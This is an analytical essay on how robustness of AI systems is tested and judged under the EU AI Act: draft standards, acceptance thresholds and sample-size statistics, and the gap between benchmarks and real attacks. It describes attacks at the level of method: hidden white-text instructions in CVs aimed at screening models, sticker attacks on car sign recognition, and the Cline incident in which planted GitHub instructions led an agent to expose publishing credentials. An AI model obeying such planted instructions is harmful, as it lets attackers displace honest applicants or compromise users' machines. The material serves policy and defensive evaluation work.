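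The European standards organisations would maintain a repository alongside these standards, listing recommended tests and benchmarks with their limitations. Providers could add new methods and describe their experience with existing ones. These additions would be informative only, until the organisations updated the official recommendations. The repository is intended to keep pace with new methods, which standards usually take years to incorporate.

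Tamponi and colleagues support the proposal by comparing two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested adversarial robustness by subjecting a model trained to detect kidney cancer in tissue images to six types of attack at three strengths each. The other tested natural robustness by taking a model trained to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and running it on American X-rays. Both studies measured how well the models separated images with and without the disease.

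The comparison shows that similar systems can receive very different tests, but it is weaker evidence that they need different tests. The kidney images also came from two sources, so natural differences between the sources could matter, and someone could alter a chest X-ray as easily as a tissue image. The tests may differ only because the two research teams were interested in different questions. A standard for medical imaging might reasonably require both kinds of test.

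The repository is only a proposal, and a provider who can choose from a long list of tests may pick the one its product passes most easily. Tamponi and colleagues want the mandatory parts of standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but a range of options always leaves some. The detailed standards would have to specify which tests are compulsory for which products, and the repository could then help providers carry them out.

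Under this combination, adversarial robustness tests should be compulsory where outsiders can influence the inputs and a wrong output could cause serious harm, and the threat model should be fixed in advance. Providers should report the results alongside clean accuracy, natural robustness and separate results for each affected group. For example, a standard for sign readers could require tests with patches of a stated size, as well as tests in fog and on clean signs. A standard for the epidemiologist's forecasts might leave out attack tests.

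## Setting the level that counts as robust enough

A standard could specify the size of the tape patches and the attacks that testers run on sign readers, so that every provider reported a comparable number. Someone would still have to decide whether a sign reader that correctly labels, for example, 70% of the altered signs is robust enough to go on sale.

Deciding whether a system is robust enough requires an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum probability of error. The provider has to set it before the test, because a provider who already knows the result can choose a criterion that the system just meets.

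### What "appropriate" means in Article 15

Article 15 describes the required level in three ways, without setting a number. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient to attack, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

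Taken literally, paragraph 4 sets no limit, since a provider could nearly always spend more money to make a system work slightly better in fog. Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specific form for unintended problems, where "appropriate" means "as resilient as possible". They then use other articles to limit what this demands. Under Article 8, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 lets a provider balance the requirements against one another and leave some risk in place, as long as it is acceptable. A provider would therefore not have to greatly reduce a system's ordinary accuracy for a small gain in robustness.

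For attacks, Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard, because paragraph 5 says only "resilient". They suggest the standards differ because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers, who keep changing their methods. The wording alone is weak evidence, since "resilient" without a qualifier could also be the stricter term. The phrase about circumstances and risks is better evidence, because it would have no purpose if systems had to withstand every attack.

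On this reading, the supplier of the hospital's diagnostic model would have to do somewhat more to handle a new X-ray machine than to handle someone altering the images. That is sensible where such attacks are rare, but harder to justify for a system that people have a strong motive to cheat.

The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider can't set the level based only on how much money its customers might lose. The level also has to keep up with the state of the art. The attack success rate on one prompt-injection benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Anthropic models, so a 5% limit may soon no longer look strict. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must review the appropriate level regularly.

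Paragraph 1 adds that systems must perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring this by how much a metric varies over time, but neither the Act nor the research literature settles how much variation is too much. If 1% of test attacks succeed in each of the first eleven months of a year and 13% succeed in the twelfth, after a software update, the average for the year is 2%. A provider with a limit of 2% could report that the system met it, although the current version is far over the limit. An acceptance criterion therefore has to state the period and the version it applies to.

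### Testing a system and testing its model

The Act applies these levels to systems, while most tests measure models. A model and the system that contains it can give very different results when the product has several parts, as in software that screens job applications. This software can count as high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment tools.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides applicant screening into five stages. The software extracts the text from a CV and a job description, converts both into numerical form, scores how well they match, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. A language model can handle the first three stages in one step.

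An applicant can attack this process by hiding an instruction in the CV, for example in white letters on a white page, that tells the model to give the applicant a high score. A recruiter doesn't see the instruction, but the model may follow it. A tester would test the model alone by pasting such instructions into its input, and the whole system by uploading complete CVs and looking at the shortlist. The results can differ because the software that extracts the text may discard the hidden part before it reaches the model.

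Suppose the model obeys 20% of the hidden instructions when it receives them directly, and the extraction software lets 5% of them through. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 1% for the whole system, but this assumes that the two weaknesses are unrelated. The actual rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the model obeys none of the instructions that get through, to 5%, if it obeys all of them. The separate tests therefore can't establish whether the system meets a limit of 1%.

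This is a problem for the component-by-component assessment that Nolte and colleagues derive from the Act. They recommend a formal description of the evaluation that includes how components depend on each other. For a screening system, testing the whole process is simpler and more reliable. Component tests are still useful for finding which part failed and for checking a part that has changed.

The recruiter makes it harder to say where the system ends. The test should measure who gets onto the shortlist, although a provider could argue that hidden text does no harm as long as recruiters reject unsuitable people at interview. The shortlist has a limited number of places, and an honest applicant who loses one to a cheat never reaches the recruiter.

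### General-purpose models inside high-risk systems

Many companies that sell screening software don't build the language model it uses. Punzi and colleagues, a group of academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, studied this arrangement. The seller is legally responsible for the screening system's compliance but may know little about the model. Under the Act, the model's developer must give the seller fairly general documentation, while the fuller technical documentation goes only to the authorities.

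The developer has its own testing duties if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 55 then requires the developer to carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming, and to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The recital on this duty mentions the circumvention of safety measures, which covers jailbreaks. Article 55 has no explicit equivalent of the robustness duty in Article 15(4), so it doesn't require the model to cope with noisy or unfamiliar data.

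It is unclear whether "adequate" protection is less than "appropriate" protection. In ordinary English, "adequate" can mean merely good enough. A lower standard might make sense for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't foresee every use. But Nolte and colleagues also point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both terms. This favours treating them as the same standard, because all language versions of an EU law have equal authority.

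The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists red teaming and other adversarial testing among the methods for evaluating a model. Developers who sign the Code agree to make their safeguards robust enough to resist jailbreaks. They must also set criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, but the Code lets them choose how strict those criteria are.

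This testing gives the screening company little evidence about hidden text. A model may refuse every request for help with a weapon and still obey an instruction in a CV to raise a score, because nothing in that instruction looks dangerous. The Code also includes a documentation form covering matters such as the model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration, but Punzi and colleagues find that it does little to close the information gap. Under the Act, the two companies should cover the remaining information in a written agreement, in which the screening company could ask for test results on hidden instructions and for notice before any change to the model.

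### The draft standards

Harmonised standards were supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a provider could check. In June 2026, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard written for the Act, on quality management. They expected the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal later that year (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). The standard covers how a company organises its work, so the required level of robustness has to come from another source.

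The most detailed public text is an international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing neural networks and complements ISO/IEC 24029-2, on mathematical proof. National standards bodies had finished voting on the draft by June 2026, but ISO still listed it as under development. The draft, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), mentions adversarial robustness in several places, but its subclause on measuring it has only two sentences. A tester can use the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and create the altered inputs with methods such as the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent.

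The draft uses the verb "can", which in standards of this kind marks only a possibility, while "shall" marks a requirement. A company could therefore follow the draft without using this metric. The draft also treats the two attacks as alternatives, although the fast gradient sign method takes a single step and often misses changes that projected gradient descent would find. A company that chose the single-step method would usually report a lower misclassification rate for the same model. The two sentences don't mention adaptive attacks or what the attacker knows.

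The draft is stricter about thresholds. The organisation must set one before the assessment, taking into account the task, the context and accepted good practice, and must justify it in writing. It can do this when it first plans the system. If it doesn't, it must do so during development, taking into account the system's baseline performance. The second option weakens the safeguard because the organisation can see how well an early version performs before deciding what to require.

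For most tests, the draft says that a system passes if its failure rate, or its loss of performance, is below the threshold. The choice of measure can change the outcome. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 clean signs, and an attack makes it mislabel another 250. Its misclassification rate under attack is 30%, its accuracy has fallen by 25 percentage points, and the attack has succeeded on 26.3% of the 950 signs that it first labelled correctly. With a threshold of 28%, the classifier fails by the first measure and passes by the other two.

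Measuring only the loss of performance also favours weak models. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 60% to 55% loses less than one whose accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, but the second is more accurate both with and without an attack. Setting a minimum accuracy under attack avoids this problem. Nolte and colleagues also warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than others. They call for research on "robustness hacking", by analogy with companies that choose whichever fairness metric suits them.

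Other parts of the draft would be useful in any standard. Testers must examine each kind of change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. After release, the organisation must keep collecting representative data and checking the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. ISO also restricts two methods to comparisons between models. One is based on how well a model separates its data, and the other on the geometry of its outputs. Neither should serve on its own as proof that a system is robust.

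CEN and CENELEC wrote the European draft standard on attacks, prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of AI systems, to support Article 15(5). It came out on 15 May 2026, and the public enquiry ends on 15 July, according to the German standards body's page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is good enough. The contents page lists clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red teaming and acceptance criteria.

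The free sample shows the headings of those clauses but not their text. According to the contents page, the clause on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as four other headings, so it can be only a few paragraphs long. That is enough space for a general rule but hardly enough for separate levels for sign readers, medical devices and recruitment tools. The introduction also allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies this in its technical documentation.

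The draft's public definitions affect what a tester would have to cover. This draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", whereas Article 15(5) refers to any input designed to cause a mistake. Tape on a stop sign changes a few pixels a great deal, so it may not count as a small perturbation, but it would still fall under the draft's definition of model evasion, which has no size limit. Hidden text in a CV fits the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection almost exactly.

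The standard for robustness in the narrower sense of Article 15(4) is further behind. It is prEN 18229-2, part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, and was originally titled "Accuracy and robustness". According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the series should let providers of Annex III systems obtain a presumption of compliance on accuracy and robustness, among other requirements. The Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), shows part 2 reaching the end of the committee stage under its original title on 5 May 2026.

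Later records disagree about the title of Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* calls it "Transparency", while DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* keeps the old title but has an abstract about transparency. DIN lists a draft of Part 2 for January 2027. It also lists new projects for Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness", both starting on 4 August 2026.

The committee most likely took accuracy and robustness out of Part 2 and gave each its own part. If so, work on robustness moved into a new project only sixteen months before Article 15 starts to apply to stand-alone systems. Part 1, on logging, had already gone out for public enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

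| Draft | Subject | Latest known status | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical tests of neural networks | Voting closed by June 2026 | The organisation sets it |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Public enquiry ended on 15 July 2026 | Short clause, text not in the free sample |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness, now apparently transparency | Draft listed for January 2027 | Probably no longer covers robustness |
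| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 | No draft listed |

### Guidance from the Spanish supervisor

Providers who can't wait for the standards have some official guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, developed a set of guides during a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guide on robustness, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), is not legally binding. AESIA revised it in December 2025 and planned to update it after the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus. It cites prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, though that may now be the wrong part of the series.

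AESIA recommends six steps. The provider decides how robust the system needs to be and which metrics will measure this, plans experiments, carries them out, analyses the results, interprets them and makes a decision. If the system isn't robust enough, the provider returns to whichever step needs correcting. AESIA offers a list of possible metrics but lets the provider choose both the metrics and the thresholds. In its example of a system that helps decide promotions, the design team sets the thresholds.

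AESIA is more specific about what happens after release. The provider must give the organisation that uses the system a way to see when robustness falls below the documented limits. If the provider can't bring robustness back within those limits, it must change the documentation and notify the organisation. This would make the threshold a continuing commitment, which gives the provider a reason not to promise too much.

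Another of AESIA's examples is software that detects false reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random and checks whether the results change. That is a reasonable test of natural robustness, but someone who wants a false report to pass would choose which words to replace. AESIA covers attacks in a separate cybersecurity guide.

A provider may not find a robustness level in the research literature either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* reduces robustness to attack to a single check of whether adversarial testing takes place. A system could pass that check even if every attack in the test succeeded.

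### A criterion for a CV-screening system

Since none of these documents supplies a number, the screening company has to write its own criterion. For hidden text, an invented but realistic claim in the form that Owotogbe and colleagues recommend could read:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the screening product with its normal settings, from the uploaded CV to the shortlist, including a named version of the supplier's language model |
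| Behaviour | An application that misses the shortlist without hidden text also misses it with hidden text |
| Attacker | An applicant who knows how the product works and can add any text that a person reading the page can't see, but can't see scores or change the software |
| Attempts | Up to 20 trial runs on the applicant's own copy of the language model, then one application |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1% of these attacks succeed, at 95% confidence |

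The company has to justify the 1% limit. Suppose a typical vacancy attracts 500 applications and 25 of them contain hidden text. If 1% of those attacks succeed, cheating puts someone on the shortlist about once every four vacancies. If 10% succeed, it happens two or three times per vacancy. Each success may take a place from an honest applicant, which affects that person's right to equal treatment. A company that expected more cheating, or shorter shortlists, would need a lower limit.

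A system that never shortlisted anyone would meet the claim, so the company should also set a minimum for how well the system ranks honest applications with the defences switched on.

To test the claim, the company takes applications that missed the shortlist, adds hidden text and submits them again. Suppose it does this 299 times and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests would be

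(1 − p)^n

If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that 299 independent attacks all fail is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A system with an attack success rate of 1% or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so passing supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 attacks, the probability would be just over 5%.

A single success changes the conclusion. After one success in 299 tests, the company can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%. If it wants to allow for a few successes, it has to plan a larger test from the start:

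| Successful attacks allowed | Tests needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Stricter limits require more tests. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 tests without a successful attack. The test also often fails systems that are only slightly better than required. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.5% meets the claim, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a successful attack. The company needs either a much better system or a larger test that allows for some successful attacks.

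Repeating the test causes the opposite problem. AESIA's advice to try again until the system is robust enough works well if the company improves the system each time and uses new attacks. But suppose the company leaves the system unchanged, runs ten separate tests of 299 attacks each, and reports only the first test in which no attack succeeds. A system with a true attack success rate of 1% then has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The company should therefore record every test, including those the system failed.

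Chance can also affect individual results. A language model may score the same CV differently each time, so an application just below the cut-off might reach the shortlist even without the hidden text. To deal with this, the tester can run both versions of each application several times and count a success only if the hidden text makes a clear difference. Testing only very weak applications would also avoid the problem, but it would make the system look safer than it is, because those applications need a much larger change in score to reach the shortlist.

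### What 299 clean tests leave open

The calculation requires the test attacks to be independent of one another, and its result applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. Suppose the tester writes 30 hidden instructions and tries each on about ten CVs. If each instruction works on all of the CVs or none of them, the company has in effect tested only 30 attacks. If none succeeds, it can claim only that the attack success rate is below about 9.5%, not below 1%.

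Attackers don't choose instructions at random either. If five of 1,000 hidden instructions work, a tester who draws from them at random will measure a success rate of about 0.5%. But an applicant who finds one of the five can post it online, and almost everyone who copies it will then succeed. Both rates are correct, but the second is the one that matters to the honest applicants.

The company can reduce this gap by treating an attacker's whole effort as one test. Each of the 299 tests would then include up to 20 trial runs on a copy of the language model, with revisions after each failure, before the final application. This matches the attacker in the claim much better than a fixed list of instructions does. The results still wouldn't apply to attackers who are more skilled than the testers or who pool their discoveries. They also wouldn't apply to visible tricks, such as filling a CV with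 words from the job advertisement, because the claim covers only hidden text.

The evidence also goes out of date if the supplier replaces the language model behind the product, because the 299 results are then for a system that the company no longer sells. The claim therefore specifies a version of the model, and the company needs its supplier to tell it about changes.

### Auditing the claim

A regulator or customer may want someone else to check all this. Owotogbe and colleagues drew their 44 audit requirements from 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. They distinguish a test, which shows how a system behaves under certain conditions, from an audit, which assesses whether the evidence supports the claim. An auditor of the screening system would ask how the company chose the 299 attacks as well as how many succeeded.

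Under the requirements, audits should use the same metrics and rules for judging results when they assess similar claims, but adapt thresholds to the risks in each field. These aims can conflict because a threshold that suits one employer makes its system harder to compare with another's. A standard could reconcile them by fixing the form of the claim and the testing method while letting the threshold vary with the risk.

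Other requirements concern what the auditor can see. Besides black-box and white-box access, Owotogbe and colleagues describe outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code and the company's own test results. An auditor would need this access to find any failed tests that the company left out. Under the requirement on outside suppliers, an auditor who can't examine the supplier's language model should state how that limits the conclusion.

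The practitioners' support for the list is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the requirements, such as using a shared vocabulary, are hard to disagree with. The team invited 1,720 people, mostly through the software site GitHub, and only 143 replied, so people who already cared about robustness audits may be overrepresented. The search for studies also covered only papers that mentioned both practitioners and an interview or survey, which could have excluded technical work on how to test.

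The requirements also have not been tried in real audits. One way to test them would be to build a screening system with a known weakness to hidden text and see whether auditors who follow the requirements find the weakness more often than auditors who don't.

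## Benchmark robustness and security in use

The screening company's claim covers only hidden text. Even if an auditor confirmed every part of it, someone could still steal a recruiter's password and edit the shortlist. An honest applicant who loses a place cares about *security in use*, meaning whether real attackers, with their own aims and means, can cause harm through the deployed system.

A robustness benchmark can overstate security in use, because real attackers don't have to stay within the perturbation budget and can attack a different component. It can also understate security, because testers often give the attacker full knowledge of the model, which few criminals have, and may leave out safeguards that would stop the attack in practice. A regulator therefore can't assume that a benchmark score is a conservative estimate of security.

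### A game that few attackers play

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences had little to do with any real security problem. In nearly all of the more than fifty papers they looked at, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may make only a change of small norm to it, and wins if the model mislabels the result.

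Gilmer and colleagues then looked for products whose attackers would have to obey such rules. They sorted attackers by what each one has to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An appearance that people can't tell from the original | No convincing example found |
| The content of a particular input | Streaming a boxing match illegally past a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A banned person in disguise passing a face-recognition camera and a guard |
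| A message or a function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The research rules most closely match the case where attackers must make changes that people can't detect, and this is the only case without a convincing example. People who watch a pirated boxing match will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small.

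The stop sign was already a common example in adversarial robustness research. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every classifier, however robust, in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

Their example of a forged cheque shows the opposite error. An attacker might alter a cheque so that a bank's classifier reads a larger amount, and a benchmark would count that as a success. But when a bank clerk compares the picture with the payment, the mismatch makes the fraud easier to catch and the transaction easier to reverse. An ordinary forgery that also fools the clerk may earn the attacker more.

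Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence of the time for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Other researchers had tried and failed to break it within its l∞ budget of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and changed only the background, leaving the digit readable, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. Without any knowledge of the model, they caused an error within six queries half of the time.

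An attacker may not need to alter the inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison mislabels 9% of unaltered photographs, while the most robust model listed there mislabels 21.2%. This attacker would need about eleven photographs, on average, to get an error from the ordinary model but only about five from the robust one. Differences in the models' designs account for part of that gap.

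Gilmer and colleagues concluded that unless a developer knows what attackers can and can't do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". One of them, Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had helped to establish the norm-based tests, disagreed with part of the reasoning. He argued in a separate passage that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

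Goodfellow proposed choosing between models according to how often an attacker will be present, as in the earlier traffic-sign calculation. In his example, a robust model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. Another model was more robust than the undefended one but was not the best choice at any rate of attack. This approach is more useful to a regulator than a general warning about benchmarks, but it requires an estimate of the attack rate, which few operators can make with confidence.

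### What attackers did instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess.

In slides from 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then carried out three case studies.

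A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

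Another case study covers Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The outer layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also combines the results and responds with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference. A benchmark of the bottom model alone would give the attacker far more information and attempts than a spammer gets.

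In the remaining case study, a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and computed no gradients. Researchers usually judge how much effort an attack takes by counting queries, so they would rate the winners' attack as easier even if it took much longer to develop.

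Apruzzese and colleagues also went through 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on attacks against machine learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of people's time.

This evidence shows that simple tricks work, but it can't rule out that some attackers use sophisticated ones. The phishing sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, that page would not have been in the sample. Incident databases also miss attacks that nobody notices. The slides' final answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

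Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues instead advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence. Both positions make sense for different purposes. A worst-case test is better for finding out whether a defence works in principle, while an insurer estimating next year's losses would want to know about the attackers its customers are likely to face.

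### How the criticism has aged

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about image-style attacks on programs that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders can't see such a program's gradients or query it freely, and they can't change each feature of network traffic at will because the features depend on one another. The paper explains these technical obstacles well, but its evidence about real attackers comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no new observations of what intruders do.

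*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients can try random changes, keep the most promising one and repeat. Gradients make this search more efficient by showing which parts of a file matter most, but the weakness exists either way. A test that uses gradients can therefore find weaknesses that a more patient attacker could find by trial and error, which is how the Square attack works on images. This leaves open whether the operator would notice and block all those attempts.

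The argument that attackers do not target the model has become hard to defend for language models. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. Writing a sentence that an agent will obey takes no mathematics, so these attacks fit the observation that real attackers prefer simple means. They are also attacks on the model's inputs, which robustness benchmarks test.

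Attacks also require less expertise than they used to. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a beginner breached 14 companies by giving vague instructions to AI agents, which did most of the work. The agents were the attacker's tools, not the target. But if attackers have avoided sophisticated methods because they take too much effort, agents that supply the skill could make those methods more attractive. The agent teams that Kurakin and colleagues used against Gemini already carry out the kind of adaptive attack that once needed a specialist.

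The broader criticism of benchmarks has held up better. *Auto-ART* lists eight assumptions that the robustness papers it collected relied on without testing. It ranks the assumption that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as the most consequential, since new attacks regularly expose weaknesses missed by sets that had seemed sufficient. *Position* (2025) extends the criticism to mathematical proofs, arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, although it could eventually help provide it.

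### Altered road signs on real cars

Road signs are a rare case in which laboratory results can be compared with tests on products. In *DARTS* (2018), researchers drove past altered signs with a camera and ran the video through an academic model, which misread the sign in more than 90% of the frames in which it detected one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. Neither result could show how often such attacks would work on consumer cars.

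Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. Each attack uses stickers to hide a sign from the car's software. The researchers had no access to that software, so they designed stickers for each attack on two public sign-recognition models, making six versions, and hoped they would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car doing both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers tried each of the 30 combinations of sticker version and function three times.

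| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Success on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack with the best published result never worked on the cars. The other two each worked in one combination, both times against the stop-sign function of the same car, and succeeded on all three runs. The average of 6.67% understates the risk to that car's owner, because an attacker with all six stickers could hide a stop sign from the car every time, at least under the test conditions.

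Wang and colleagues found one reason for the gap between laboratory and road results. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it, even if the sign had been out of view for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker therefore has to prevent detection at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it.

A benchmark that averages an attack's success rate over video frames can overstate or understate the attack's effect on a car that remembers the signs it has detected. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time at each, independently of the others. The benchmark would give a success rate of 90%, but the car misses the sign only if the sticker works all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack meant to make the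 car see a sign that doesn't exist has to work only once, so if it works 10% of the time at each chance, its probability of success is about 65%.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks dropped from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Memory can't fully explain which cars resist attack, because the car that failed does remember stop signs and the only car without such a memory withstood every attack.

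The field results also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and had to recreate the attacks because the original code was not public. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level, so a zero for any single combination is weak evidence. Tests on real cars are closer to security in use, but they take so much work that the sample stays small.

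### Three attacks on deployed systems

Cline, which makes an AI assistant for programmers, used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problems users reported on GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, someone planted instructions for that agent and used a file cache to reach the credentials for publishing new versions of the product. On 17 February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline's *Post-mortem* gives an exposure of about eight hours and describes the added program as legitimate software, so the attack did much less damage than it could have.

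A prompt-injection benchmark like AgentDojo, with instructions planted in problem reports, could have shown that the sorting agent was vulnerable. But it would have counted the attack as complete once the agent followed those instructions. It would not have shown that a small mistake could become a serious one because the sorting process shared stored files with the process that released new versions.

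Conventional security measures could have stopped the attack at several points. Cline could have kept the two processes apart and given the agent fewer permissions. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a security researcher's advice to publish software only through a verified process and to disable the older kind of credential that the attacker used. A researcher had reported the weakness to Cline before the attack, but the programmer Simon Willison writes that the company failed to deal with the report promptly.

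In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that results there were much better after Anthropic improved the model and added a second agent as its manager. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

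Most of the usual benchmarks would have missed this weakness, because they test for instructions that outsiders plant in documents or for the harmful content that jailbreaks try to produce, and haggling for a discount involves neither. A useful test would have let people try to talk the agent into bad deals over many turns, and measured the money lost. Anthropic's office trial was close to such a test, but the agent did better there than with the newspaper's staff, so the results of even a realistic trial depend on who takes part. Ordinary business controls, such as a minimum price for each item, a spending limit and human approval for unusual orders, would have helped no matter what the customers wrote.

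Attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they spent five months gaining access to employees' computers. They compromised one through a tampered developer tool and another through a coding test sent to an engineer in a fake job interview. They then used the second computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two developers' systems, and carried out the theft with stolen credentials. An expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* sees the company's own AI tools as part of the attack.

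The attackers may have deceived the AI tool, or they may have used it through the engineer's normal access. In the second case, no robustness benchmark would have caught the problem, because a tool that accepts commands only from authorised users will also accept them from someone who has taken over an authorised user's computer. Limiting what the tool could reach and requiring separate approval for large transfers would have given better protection, though neither measure would have raised the tool's robustness score.

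### What benchmarks can still do

A supporter of benchmarks can reply that they can expose a defence that doesn't work, even though they were never meant to replace the rest of security. The car that missed the stop signs failed against two attacks that researchers had published years earlier. Its manufacturer could have printed the same stickers and found the weakness before selling the car, even without a perfect model of criminals.

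Benchmarks also let developers compare versions of a product. A developer can run the same attacks before and after each update, with the same number of attempts, and investigate any increase in successful attacks. Tests on real cars are too slow for this, and incidents are too rare.

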